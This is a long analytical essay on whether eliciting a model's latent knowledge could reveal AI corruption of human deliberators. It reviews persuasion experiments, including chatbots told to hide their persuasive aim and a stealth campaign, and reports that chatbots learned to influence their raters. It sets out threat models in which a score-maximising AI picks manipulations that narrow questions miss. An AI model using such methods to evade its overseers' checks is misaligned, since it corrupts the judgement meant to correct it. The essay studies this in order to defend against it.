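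### Do warnings help?

In the follow-up study, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

A different kind of warning worked better against a chatbot that stated its arguments openly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6. They took the policies and the chatbot's instructions from a large earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), choosing issues on which AI had already proved persuasive and the most effective set of instructions. The instructions told the model to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide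 that it was trying to persuade.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The label added little information, since at least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its purpose. This group argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

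The successful notice may have worked because it told people exactly what to discount. Or people may find it easier to argue with a chatbot than with a tool that completes their sentences. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

This result is encouraging for the delegation scheme. People learned the chatbot's instructions from the notice, and an honest reporter could give them the same information by answering a simple question. But about half of the effect remained even though people had read the plan in advance. People can therefore notice manipulation without fully resisting it, so the experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026) records both whether they flag a manipulative message and whether they follow its advice anyway. There may also be no instructions to disclose. The chatbots described in the previous section learned to influence their raters during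 training, without anyone telling them to.

### Influence in ordinary use

Chatbots can be very persuasive in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they are now more persuasive than human experts, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the finding from opinions to behaviour. But researchers usually choose the topic in such experiments, and that topic may never come up when people use AI for their own purposes.

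*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three American states. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other groups used an ordinary version. At the end, some people from those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their position.

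Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, that would correspond to a change of about 1 percentage point from the hidden campaign and 21 from the conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden campaign was growing.

The hidden campaign had few opportunities to influence people. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the platform, but 40% of the group had still seen no mention of it by the end. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average less than 0.06 standard deviations for each of them.

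A hidden slant worked much better when the subject did come up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot secretly presented social media favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The main result is reassuring for people who use AI to plan trips or fix code, but less so for the deliberators. Their job is to discuss what they value and whom to trust next, so an AI with an interest in their conclusions would usually have a chance to influence them. If they rely on AI in these discussions, their situation is closer to the side experiment than to the hidden campaign.

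*Who's in Charge* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for patterns that could leave users with less control over their own beliefs and values. These conversations include personal questions that no experimenter would assign. One pattern is "reality distortion", as when a model invents a statistic and the user accepts it without question. Another is "value judgment distortion", as when a model confidently passes judgement on someone's character instead of helping the user clarify what matters to them. A reader can find these patterns in a transcript without asking the user anything, but can't tell from it whether the user still held the resulting opinion a year later.

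### Unnoticed influence can improve a judgement

People can benefit from an influence they don't notice. A student may pick up a teacher's habit of checking sources without realising where it came from. Large shifts can be improvements too. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, more than the open conversation about basic income moved opinions.

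People who resist an influence can also end up with worse beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Without a warning, their agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When participants first read that the model was biased against their political party, the fall was up to 28% smaller. The warned participants argued more, but if the economists are right, the warning left them further from the truth than the participants who weren't warned.

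So we can't tell whether an influence corrupted the deliberators by asking whether they noticed it. The experiments on writing assistants and choice blindness show that people's opinions can change without their knowledge, but they don't show that the new opinions were worse. Questions such as the death penalty have no agreed answer to measure those opinions against. A later section discusses the philosophical question of what makes an influence manipulative.

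### What a denial is worth

Suppose we ask the deliberators whether anything has improperly shifted their judgement. Perhaps 95% of those whose judgement is sound will say no. In the 2023 writing experiment, between 66% and 80% of the people with a slanted assistant did not think it had influenced them. If 75% of corrupted deliberators would also say no, a denial multiplies the odds that a deliberator's judgement is sound by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3. Odds of 9 to 1 then rise only to about 11 to 1, whereas the good check in the first section raised them to 171 to 1.

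The 75% figure is a rough guess. Not everyone with a slanted assistant changed their mind, so some who denied being influenced were right. But even if only half of the corrupted deliberators denied it, the odds would rise only to 17 to 1. Self-report is weak evidence either way, and an AI could weaken it further to get a clean report by choosing the kinds of influence that people are least likely to notice.

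These experiments were also very short compared with the deliberation that Christiano and colleagues have in mind. Most lasted minutes, and the longest about three months. Some of the effects faded, as the effect of the false survey answers did within a week, so a single nudge early in a long deliberation might not matter much. But an AI that stayed with the deliberators could keep renewing its influence, and no experiment has measured what decades of this would do. The deliberators couldn't rely on memory to see how far they had drifted, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. They would need a reliable record of what they used to think.

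## Which corruptions would narrow answers reveal or miss?

People are bad at identifying what has shifted their own judgement, but an honest reporter would not have to rely on their testimony, because it draws on the predictor's model of events, which may include things that no deliberator saw. If someone has replaced a delegate with an actor, the reporter can disclose this even if the actor insists that nothing is wrong. But even a perfectly honest reporter's answers would not reveal some corruptions.

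### Asking why the people look well

When H₀ looks at a predicted future and sees healthy people going about their day, H₀ has a simple story in mind about how the picture arose. The AI met people's needs and kept them safe, they carried on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want the answers to separate this story from every other history that would produce the same footage. Their examples start with the recording and move closer and closer to the people themselves:

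- The data does not come from the camera at all.
- The camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a person.
- It films solid objects, but they are automata that someone built to look human.
- It films real humans, but they are actors with training in how to seem happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

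Asking whether the camera works would not reveal the automata, and asking whether the figures are human would not reveal the actors. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask more generally why the person on camera looks the same as the person who was there yesterday. Normally the reason is that it is the same person, and people don't change much in a day. If a kidnapper has replaced her with a double, the likeness exists because someone worked to produce it.

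All six histories involve extra work of this kind. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people living normally only if someone works hard to make it do so. Machines that control a woman's neurons could make her do many things, and she keeps behaving like herself only because someone operates the machines to imitate her.

As with the diamond, H₀ can reject the plan without knowing how the trick works. People can therefore catch deceptions they could never understand, as long as those deceptions contradict a causal story they already have.

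### Bob's two answers

People don't have a causal story for everything. If Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10 and he says "7", nobody expects an explanation beyond randomness. Christiano and colleagues would still accept that explanation if a tiny machine in Bob's brain had tipped him towards 7 by changing the electrical field in one neuron. People don't know the detailed chemistry of neurons, and the machine's chemistry is another detail they don't know.

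Now Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time people can explain his answer by saying that he knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. They can't say how his brain stores the fact, but their explanation refers to whatever part of the brain does so. If someone has replaced that part with a machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce it, then it is false that Bob said "Paris" because he learned it in school, and an honest reporter could not give that explanation.

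A deliberator's conclusions resemble both answers. People can name some of the causes of a moral conviction, such as an upbringing, a book or a bereavement. But two sisters with the same upbringing can read the same book and disagree about it, and their friends will attribute the difference to temperament, mood or luck. An AI that influences someone through the causes people can't pin down is like the machine that made Bob say "7".

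### Tracing origins

A question about where something came from can have a clear answer even when a question about what it is does not. Suppose someone replaces every piece of a chair with an identical one. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but either way, it looks the same because someone chose matching pieces, not because nothing happened to it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a follow-up to the 2021 report, develops this into a proposed method that would first identify the normal reason why a diamond appears on camera, then test whether the same reason applies in each new case. Even an atom-for-atom replica, which no examination of the stone could expose, would fail this test because of its history. A diamond normally stays as it is because its atoms sit in a stable arrangement that small disturbances can't upset.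 During the theft, the disturbance was enormous, and the arrangement stayed the same because the thief engineered that result.

Christiano and colleagues make the same point with a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch. It may be unclear whether this arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, and they don't expect the reporter to decide, but people can ask where it came from. Unlike the assembled strawberry, an ordinary one grew on a plant, which grew from another plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

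They hope to show in a similar way that human reflection is working correctly. People would trace a delegate's state of mind back through ordinary days of talking, reading and sleeping to someone who lived before the AI could have interfered.

An unbroken history is weaker evidence about minds than about strawberries. Each strawberry plant closely resembles its parent, so an unbroken chain is good evidence that the last plant is normal. But deliberation is supposed to change people. A series of ordinary-looking days, filled with books and conversations, may turn a thoughtful student into a wise judge or a fanatic. The fanatic's history shows that she is a real person with a continuous life, but it doesn't show that her reasoning was sound.

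In the comments on paulfchristiano's (2022) forum post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a user called Vaniver raised a related problem. Nobody can check that a new cancer drug works "for the normal reason", because no patient has ever recovered that way. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. So people must decide which steps in the causal chain have to be normal. This is fairly easy for the cancer patient, since the camera and the patient should be genuine while the cure may be new.

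Corruption is harder to detect when a delegate has changed her mind. Her words should express what she thinks in the normal way, but she should be free to think new things for new reasons. A manipulator can change her view without disrupting how she normally forms and reports it. She hears an argument, weighs it, agrees with it and reports her view sincerely, and only the choice of argument is unusual.

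The method also needs a definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have in 2022. Simpler detectors look for unusual activity inside a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that they separate normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks.

### Six ways to corrupt a delegate

The table below applies the test to six corruptions. It assumes that people ask the obvious questions and that the predictor knows what happened.

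| What happens to the delegate | Would narrow answers reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She is dead, and fake footage shows her alive | Yes | People know what death is, and the footage has an abnormal origin |
| A double has taken her place | Yes | The likeness comes from someone's work and not from her survival |
| Someone coerces her | Usually | Whether anyone threatened her is a plain fact, but gradual dependence may involve no threat |
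| Someone drugs her | Often | The reporter can disclose what went into her food, though people may not know what it does to her judgement |
| Someone cleverly persuades her | Only in part | The reporter can expose lies, but hearing an argument and agreeing is also how people normally change their minds |
| A virus slowly changes her values | The infection perhaps, but not the change | Early symptoms are slight, and the later change can pass for ordinary growth |

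The reporter is clearly better placed to reveal coercion than the delegate, who may be too frightened to mention the threat. It would reveal much less about the town that depends on one AI, where the truthful answer to "Has anyone been threatened?" is no.

With drugs, a cautious rule can make up for some of what people don't know. H₀ could reject every plan in which someone secretly adds a substance to a delegate's food, whatever the substance does. This works because secret additions to food are rare and people don't need them. The rule would be hard to extend to other things that affect mood and attention, such as diet, noise, daylight and air quality, because nearly every plan changes some of them and would be rejected.

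Christiano and colleagues say that narrow answers cannot, in general, detect clever persuasion or the virus. This may be slightly too pessimistic about the virus. People understand infection, and the question "Did anyone release an engineered virus?" has a clear answer. But if the AI let a natural virus spread when it could have stopped it, the reporter could truthfully answer no. And most people already carry many mild viruses, so someone who learns that she carries one more has no reason to think it will affect her opinions twenty years later.

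Narrow questions about how a message came about can also uncover some persuasion. In the earlier example of the woman who gave up her religion, people could ask whether an AI had tested its arguments on a model of her. A yes wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good tutor may also test explanations on a model of the student. An AI can also get the same effect without testing any arguments, if it compares whole plans by their scores and the highest-scoring plan happens to place the right book where the woman will find it. The reporter would then truthfully answer no.

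### Two worlds with the same answers

The way an honest reporter works limits how far people could close these gaps by thinking of better questions.

Christiano and colleagues represent people's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends on certain others with known probabilities. One variable might be the diamond's location, and another whether the guard is awake. The predictor has its own network, which may be far larger and contain very different variables. To answer a question, the honest reporter works out the values of the human variables from the predictor's variables, then answers as a person who knew those values would.

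Let z be everything the predictor represents about a world, and let h(z) be the resulting values of the human variables. The answer to any narrow question Q then depends on z only through h(z):

answer = A(Q, h(z)).

Suppose the deliberators are sound in world z₁ and corrupted in world z₂, but h(z₁) = h(z₂). Then A(Q, h(z₁)) = A(Q, h(z₂)) for every question Q, so people would get the same answers in both worlds, no matter how many questions they asked or in what order.

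The condition h(z₁) = h(z₂) is strict because the human variables cover hidden facts as well as visible ones. A secret murder or a fake diamond would change them. The deliberators' conclusions are human variables too, so they must be the same in both worlds. The worlds differ only in how those conclusions came about, at a level of detail that people don't represent.

For example, a woman sits by a café window on a wet afternoon, hears a certain song, talks to a stranger and over the following years comes to a new view of what society owes the old. In z₁ these details were accidents, while in z₂ an AI brought them about because its plan scored well, and the plan scored well because this exact combination would change her view. The café, song, stranger and opinion are the same in both worlds, and in both, people would attribute to chance whatever part of her change of mind they couldn't explain.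 Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow answers cannot distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

People could ask whether anyone arranged the afternoon for its effect on her. If a human conspirator did, an honest reporter should disclose it. If an AI did, the question is about what the AI was trying to do. Christiano and colleagues prefer questions about the outside world, partly because they avoid claims about an AI's aims. A search that ranks plans by score may also have no aim that corresponds to "tipping her".

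Crude manipulation is easier to catch because it produces patterns. If ten people each pick a number from 1 to 10 at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is one in a billion, so if they did, people would look for a common cause. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example in which ten guests fall ill after a party. Overseers who believe in miasma would blame bad air. The reporter's answer may support them if the illness spread in the way that "miasma" usually describes, but not if a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list. An AI that turned a whole town towards one opinion in a week would leave a correlation of this kind, but it may be able to redirect the chain by swaying a single delegate, which would leave none.

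Planning makes this worse. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 leave the deliberators sound, 80 corrupt them in ways that narrow answers reveal, and 20 corrupt them in ways that the answers miss. If the AI picks at random from the plans that remain after the 80 are rejected, the odds of soundness improve from 9 to 1 to 45 to 1. But if it picks the plan with the highest score, and the 20 undetected plans score best because they make the judges easier to please, it will always choose a corrupting plan. The check could then provide no protection, even though it catches four-fifths of the corrupting plans.

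### A copy with a different conscience

The problem can arise without vague influences such as songs and weather. Suppose a dying woman asks a machine to copy her, and her friends accept the copy as the next delegate. The copy has her memories, voice and sense of humour, but cares slightly less about people far away.

Tracing origins doesn't help here. If the friends ask whether this is the original woman, the reporter will say no, but they know that already. They would get the same answer about a perfectly faithful copy. The test would be valuable for revealing secret copying, but it doesn't detect the difference in her judgement.

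Extra sensors would not expose the difference either. Even if cameras recorded everything the copy does and scanners recorded every neuron, her friends wouldn't know which pattern of neural activity amounts to caring a little less about distant people. Nothing she does would look out of character, because the original woman might have done the same on another day.

The friends could test the copy on a long list of moral questions that the original had answered before her death. Suppose they know that she repeated her earlier answers 90% of the time, while the copy would match them 89% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, they would need more than 7,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even then, they would learn only that the copy's judgement differs from the original's, and a year of honest reflection might have changed her judgement by more.

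They could also ask the reporter whether the copy judges as the original would have. If the copy enjoyed cruelty, the answer would clearly be no. For a slight shift there may be no clear answer, because words like "same" and "unmanipulated" have vague boundaries, which the next section examines. Narrow elicitation is meant to give correct answers only in clear cases. Yet a slight shift could matter a lot if the copy and everyone after her each choose a successor who shares it.

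### Misleading evidence and states nobody understands

The SmartVault and the copied woman illustrate different problems. The vault's owner has misleading evidence, and if she saw the empty pedestal, she would know at once that something was wrong. The copied woman's friends could have every fact about her neurons and still not know what to think. An honest reporter corrects misleading evidence, but it can't make people understand something they have no concepts for.

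A plan can also use means that nobody understands and still produce a result that anyone would recognise. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on a vault's computers that exploits unknown facts about transistors. The vault's owner couldn't follow the attack, but she could understand that the diamond is gone. Narrow answers are enough in such cases because they only have to describe the result. The copied woman is a harder case because her friends don't understand the result.

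Christiano and colleagues accept that people may be unable to understand, or even ask about, some important events. This is a reasonable risk when the events happen outside the deliberators. If an AI builds something incomprehensible in a distant desert, people who remain safe can study it for a century before deciding what they think of it. But if the incomprehensible change is in the deliberators themselves, it also affects how they will later study and judge it.

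In the comments on the 2022 follow-up, the researcher Ramana Kumar described how the predictor could also be a source of misunderstanding. A part of the predictor that seems to represent the fact that objects stay where they are might represent something else that happened to agree with this throughout training. In a new case, the predictor could then forecast the footage correctly by its usual mechanism even though the diamond was no longer safe. Because the normal explanation would still account for the forecast, the test would raise no alarm.

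Christiano replied that he couldn't see how this would happen and asked for a concrete example. He wanted to know what would make the diamond look undisturbed, and whether it would be something people could describe, such as a theft, or something completely beyond them. He proposed cautiously flagging a new case whenever some explanation accounts for the behaviour seen in training but not for the new case, even if another explanation covers both.

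Christiano also gave an example from number theory of how one result can have two causes. To test whether a number n is prime, we can check whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, whatever whole number we choose for x. So do a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. These pass for a different reason than primes do, and a small change to the test is enough to tell them apart. Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produced the same output and no efficient method could distinguish them, but he did not know why such a method should exist in general.

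If it does hold, a thief would find it very hard to fake the diamond's image on camera without giving that image a different explanation from the normal one. Persuasion may be different because ordinary and corrupting persuasion may work through the same mechanism in the delegate's mind. She could agree with an argument that a friend happened to mention, or with the same argument after an AI picked it from thousands, and have exactly the same thoughts in both cases. The cases differ in how the argument was chosen, so a method that examines only her thinking would not find the difference.

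### Facts the predictor never works out

Honest answers can also reflect only what the predictor represents. Suppose a plan permanently disconnects the vault's sensors from the room and feeds them the data they would have produced if the AI had done nothing. The predictor can then forecast the footage without tracking the real diamond. To save computation, it might use its only diamond variable for the diamond in the false footage. An honest reporter would translate this variable and answer that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief had taken it.

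People could avoid this mistake by asking whether the sensors still show the real room. The predictor must have the information that they don't, because its shortcut works only if the real room will never appear on camera again.

A plan that creates a second AI, smarter than the predictor, is harder to check. A club player facing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Similarly, the predictor may predict that the second AI will keep the footage looking normal without being able to predict how. If people ask about tampering, the reporter may therefore have no useful answer. They would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. In both examples a suitable question exists, but people must think of it, and nothing guarantees that they have thought of every question they need.

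The same could happen with deliberators. A predictor might predict with high confidence that the hundredth delegate will say she is content, without ever determining whether her AI adviser talked her into it. If its training rewards only accurate forecasts of what people will say and do, it may not need to determine that.

One reply is that an AI can't exploit a fact it doesn't know. If the system has never worked out where the diamond is, it can't use that knowledge against the owner. Christiano and colleagues also limit their goal to what the model knows, asking only that it never give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one.

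This reply is convincing if the same system makes the plans and answers the questions. If a separate planner proposes the plans, that planner may have information about why a plan works that the predictor lacks. Similarly, a student who has copied an essay knows where it came from, while the teacher may have to search a library to find out. Designers could reduce this gap by building the planner, predictor and reporter as small parts on top of one large shared network, so that the reporter can use whatever the planner has computed.

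Sharing knowledge would not help against a planner that has no knowledge to share. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the SmartVault's planner as a brute-force search, which finds a winning plan without any understanding of why it works. The search could still select a plan that exploits something the predictor has failed to represent, because that plan scored highly. An accurate predictor makes this less likely, but it can predict the footage accurately without representing everything that matters to the people in it.

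### What ambitious elicitation would add

With ambitious elicitation, the AI could warn a delegate of influences she would disapprove of. It might explain that her infection will make her indifferent to her children in twenty years, or that an argument convinces her only because she hasn't slept. It might tell the copied woman's friends how her conscience differs and what that will lead her to do.

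If people have no variable for the relevant influence, nothing in h(z) corresponds to it, so the AI could not give such answers by translation alone. It would have to teach them a new concept, which adds a variable to their network, and predict what they would think of the influence once they understood it.

Christiano and colleagues have doubts about their training methods. One reason to share those doubts is that the reporter learns from questions whose answers people can grade, and people can't grade answers about concepts they don't have.

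AI assistants might first teach people the missing concepts. Christiano and colleagues consider this as a way to get better training data, but they find that even if the assistants are honest, teaching people what a model has learned could take far more computation than training it did. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, improves a model's predictions through many small adjustments, and nobody has to understand the result. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could require much more computation than one that predicts how proteins fold.

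A more radical idea is to skip the lessons and give people whichever network predicts best. But that network might have no variables for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers, in which case people could not use it to answer the questions they care about. Likewise, a network that predicted every word a delegate would say might contain nothing that corresponds to "her own judgement".

Teaching people would also influence them. Suppose an AI gives the deliberators a new theory of manipulation, and they use it to decide which of their past changes of mind to trust. Even if every statement in the theory were true, the AI could have explained other truths instead, which might have led them to trust different changes of mind. To check that the lesson had not corrupted them, they would need to know how the AI chose it and whether they would approve of that choice, which is again an ambitious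 question.

Christiano and colleagues therefore try to do without ambitious answers. They hope to expose cases of subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that makes its viewer love paperclips, by comparing many possible futures rather than by asking the AI about the manipulation.

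## Do "alive", "free" and "unmanipulated" have determinate answers?

A reporter can answer a question correctly only if the question has a correct answer. "Is the diamond in the vault?" nearly always has one, but "Is this delegate unmanipulated?" may not, because people disagree about where manipulation begins and many everyday influences are borderline.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect such borderline cases to matter, because any doubt about whether people are alive and well would itself be a sign of trouble.

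### Accept only a clear yes

This argument suggests accepting a plan only if the answer to every safety question is clearly yes, and treating any unclear answer as an alarm. Similarly, a cook who throws out milk whenever she has doubts about it never has to decide exactly when milk turns sour.

The reporter doesn't apply this rule by itself, because it only has to avoid answers that it knows are clearly worse than another. In a borderline case neither answer is clearly worse, so the reporter is allowed to answer "yes, they are safe". An AI that searches through thousands of plans could then choose a borderline future that happened to get a yes.

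To tell a clear yes from an arbitrary one, people could replace the vague question with several precise ones. To check that a delegate is alive, they could ask whether her heart is beating, whether she breathes unaided and whether she was awake and talking today. They would accept the plan only if every answer was yes. The test of causal history similarly replaces "Is this really a strawberry?" with "Did it grow on a plant?"

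Asking precise questions produces false alarms. Suppose people ask ten of them, and a sound future fails each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 60% of sound futures would then pass all ten. This does little harm if the AI has hundreds of other sound plans to choose from, but much more if the false alarms all fall on the same kind of future. For example, if one of the questions is "Does she still believe what she believed last year?", the rule will reject every future in which she learns something important, no matter how many plans the AI considers.

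The rule is therefore cheap when ordinary good lives get a clear yes, and expensive when they don't.

### Alive

It is usually clear whether someone is alive, and the best-known disputes concern patients whose brains have stopped working. Many countries treat such patients as dead even if a ventilator keeps their hearts beating, but their criteria differ. American law generally requires the whole brain to have stopped, while British doctors test only the brainstem. Some religious groups and philosophers do not accept that brain death is death.

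In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law exempts people whose religion rejects brain death, and she stayed on a ventilator there until 2018. The two states recorded dates of death more than four years apart.

The rule handles this dispute well. A patient in this condition can't deliberate, so the scheme loses nothing by refusing to use her as a delegate, whichever state was right. And if a plan would leave many of the deliberators on ventilators, people have good reason to reject it even if they haven't settled the definition of death.

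Gradual replacement is a harder case because people may want it. Suppose a woman has a disease that slowly destroys her brain, and surgeons replace her failing neurons with artificial ones, a few each night for ten years. Every morning she wakes up feeling like herself. Philosophers disagree about whether she would survive this, and more facts about the surgery might not settle the question.

People could set aside whether she is the same person and ask why she resembles her former self, as they could with the chair whose pieces someone replaced. She resembles her former self because her surgeons chose neurons that match the old ones. But a double might also resemble her because someone chose matching features, so people would have to ask whether the new neurons continue her thinking or only imitate its results.

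That question can also be unclear. Unlike the machine that made Bob say "Paris", artificial neurons might preserve the memory he formed in school. The usual explanation of his answer would then seem roughly right, but people could reasonably disagree about how much of the original mechanism must remain.

Such cases hardly arise in a week-long deliberation, but over several centuries this kind of surgery might become as ordinary as a hip replacement. The rule would then reject most good futures unless people first decided what they think about artificial neurons.

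### Free

On one common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a more demanding view of freedom, which he calls non-domination. On his view, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to keep him happy.

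In their 2021 proposal, Christiano and colleagues would not ask the AI to report tiny machines in people's brains that could influence when their neurons fire but "just aren't doing much right now". These people are still free if freedom means non-interference, but not if it means non-domination, because whoever controls the machines could use them at any time.

McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* recounts a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt that supports disregarding idle machines. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Black, who also wants Smith dead, has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones if Jones is about to back out. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones acted freely and was responsible for the shooting, although he could not have done otherwise. Similarly, a delegate's conclusion may be her own if the machines in her brain played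 no part in it.

But a conclusion can be her own and still be weak evidence about the plan she is judging. Suppose that, left alone, she would approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Her approval would make the odds that a plan is good nine times higher. If the machines would step in whenever she was about to say no, she would approve every plan, and we would learn nothing from her approval alone. We would also need to know whether the machines had stepped in this time, and nobody would ask that without knowing the machines were there. So even someone who accepts Frankfurt's conclusion has reason to ask about idle machines.

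If people applied Pettit's standard to the AI, however, perhaps nobody would count as free. An AI that can defend a city and run its hospitals can probably interfere with anyone who lives there. Pettit allows that power does not dominate people who control it, as citizens may control their government through elections and courts. The deliberators are supposed to control the AI through their verdicts, but they do so only if the AI has not shaped those verdicts. They would therefore need to know that their judgement is their own before they could establish that they are free.

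People can also honestly answer "no" to every question about interference and still seem unfree. McKenna quotes the philosopher Robert Kane on *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned society. Its inhabitants can do whatever they choose, and nobody threatens or punishes them. But the planners have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. The society's founder calls it "the freest place on earth", and honest answers about locks, threats and punishments would support him. Kane objects that the inhabitants' purposes are not their own, because the planners created them.

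### What counts as manipulation?

People might ask whether the planners manipulated the inhabitants in order to decide whether the inhabitants' purposes are their own. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most proposed definitions into those based on trickery, pressure or bypassing reason.

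Few manipulators bypass their target's reason. A person who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, perhaps almost constantly. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a drink without giving them anything to think about.

Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence be hidden. This covers many tricks of presentation, but it misses a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone. Others count any influence that works by non-rational means. That covers the nagging, but also a frightening photograph that warns people not to text while driving, and smart clothes at a job interview. Most people would not call the photograph or the clothes manipulation.

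On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a mistake, such as a false belief, an unjustified suspicion or excessive guilt, as Shakespeare's Iago does to Othello. Some philosophers who hold this account say the manipulator must regard the resulting belief or feeling as faulty, while others say it must actually be faulty. The difference matters for an AI that ranks plans by their scores, because it might not evaluate whether a delegate's new belief is justified. If manipulation requires the manipulator to regard the belief as faulty, such an AI could change the delegate's mind in any way without manipulating her.

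Nagging and emotional blackmail are problems for the trickery account too. A man who threatens to sulk unless his friend cancels a trip may be telling the truth. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential, but argues it "fails where it matters most".

The pressure account covers the sulking friend. It also covers a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so she takes it to stay on good terms with him. But Iago manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure accept this, and claim only that some manipulation works this way.

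Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would not explain what the two have in common. Michael Klenk tries to explain this by the influencer's attitude. On his account, someone manipulates people by influencing them without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. This fits an AI that chooses messages only for their effect on a score. But the account may be too broad, because such an AI would be manipulating people even when the highest-scoring message happened to be an excellent argument.

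Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no definition of this kind will succeed. He describes manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a psychological weakness, lacking transparency or having effects that the person doesn't want. An influence can have many or few of these features, each to different degrees, and no clear boundary separates manipulation from other influence. Cohen also counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as putting a nervous guest at ease by non-rational means, and thinks people could hardly get along without them.

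If Cohen is right, the rule of accepting only a clear yes works much worse for "unmanipulated" than for "alive". An ordinary person is clearly alive, but on any given day her son may nag her, a colleague may flatter her and a charity may show her a sad photograph before asking for money. Many such influences are unclear cases of manipulation, so the rule would reject nearly every human life, even when the world is going well.

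Asking about specific features instead would help, as some philosophers recommend for practical ethics. "Did anyone lie to her?" and "Did anyone threaten her?" have fairly clear answers, but those answers don't settle whether the person's judgement is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Another way of helping might have been better, but the manipulation seems to support her own considered decision.

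### Whose judgement is it?

Other philosophers look for the answer in how a person came to have her values. Alfred Mele imagines two philosophy professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work over many years. Beth is just as talented but prefers a more varied life, so their dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, when she thinks about it, fully approves of her devotion. The two women now have the same values, but Mele holds that only Ann's are autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

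John Christman also considers a desire's history, but he gives more weight to the person's own response to it. Roughly, a person's desire is autonomous if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it. This suits a scheme that leaves the hard questions to the deliberators. But an influence can change the reflection as well as the desire. An inhabitant of Walden Two might learn everything about her conditioning and be grateful for it. Christman requires that the reflection be free of distorting influences, but then someone has to decide which influences distort it.

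Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases to argue that no history of this kind can make people responsible for what they do if earlier causes determine all their actions. McKenna summarises the cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and produce each of his mental states by a radio-like technology, moment by moment. They make him reason his way to the killing.
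2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to be selfish much of the time, but they can't control him afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where physical causes determine everything that happens.

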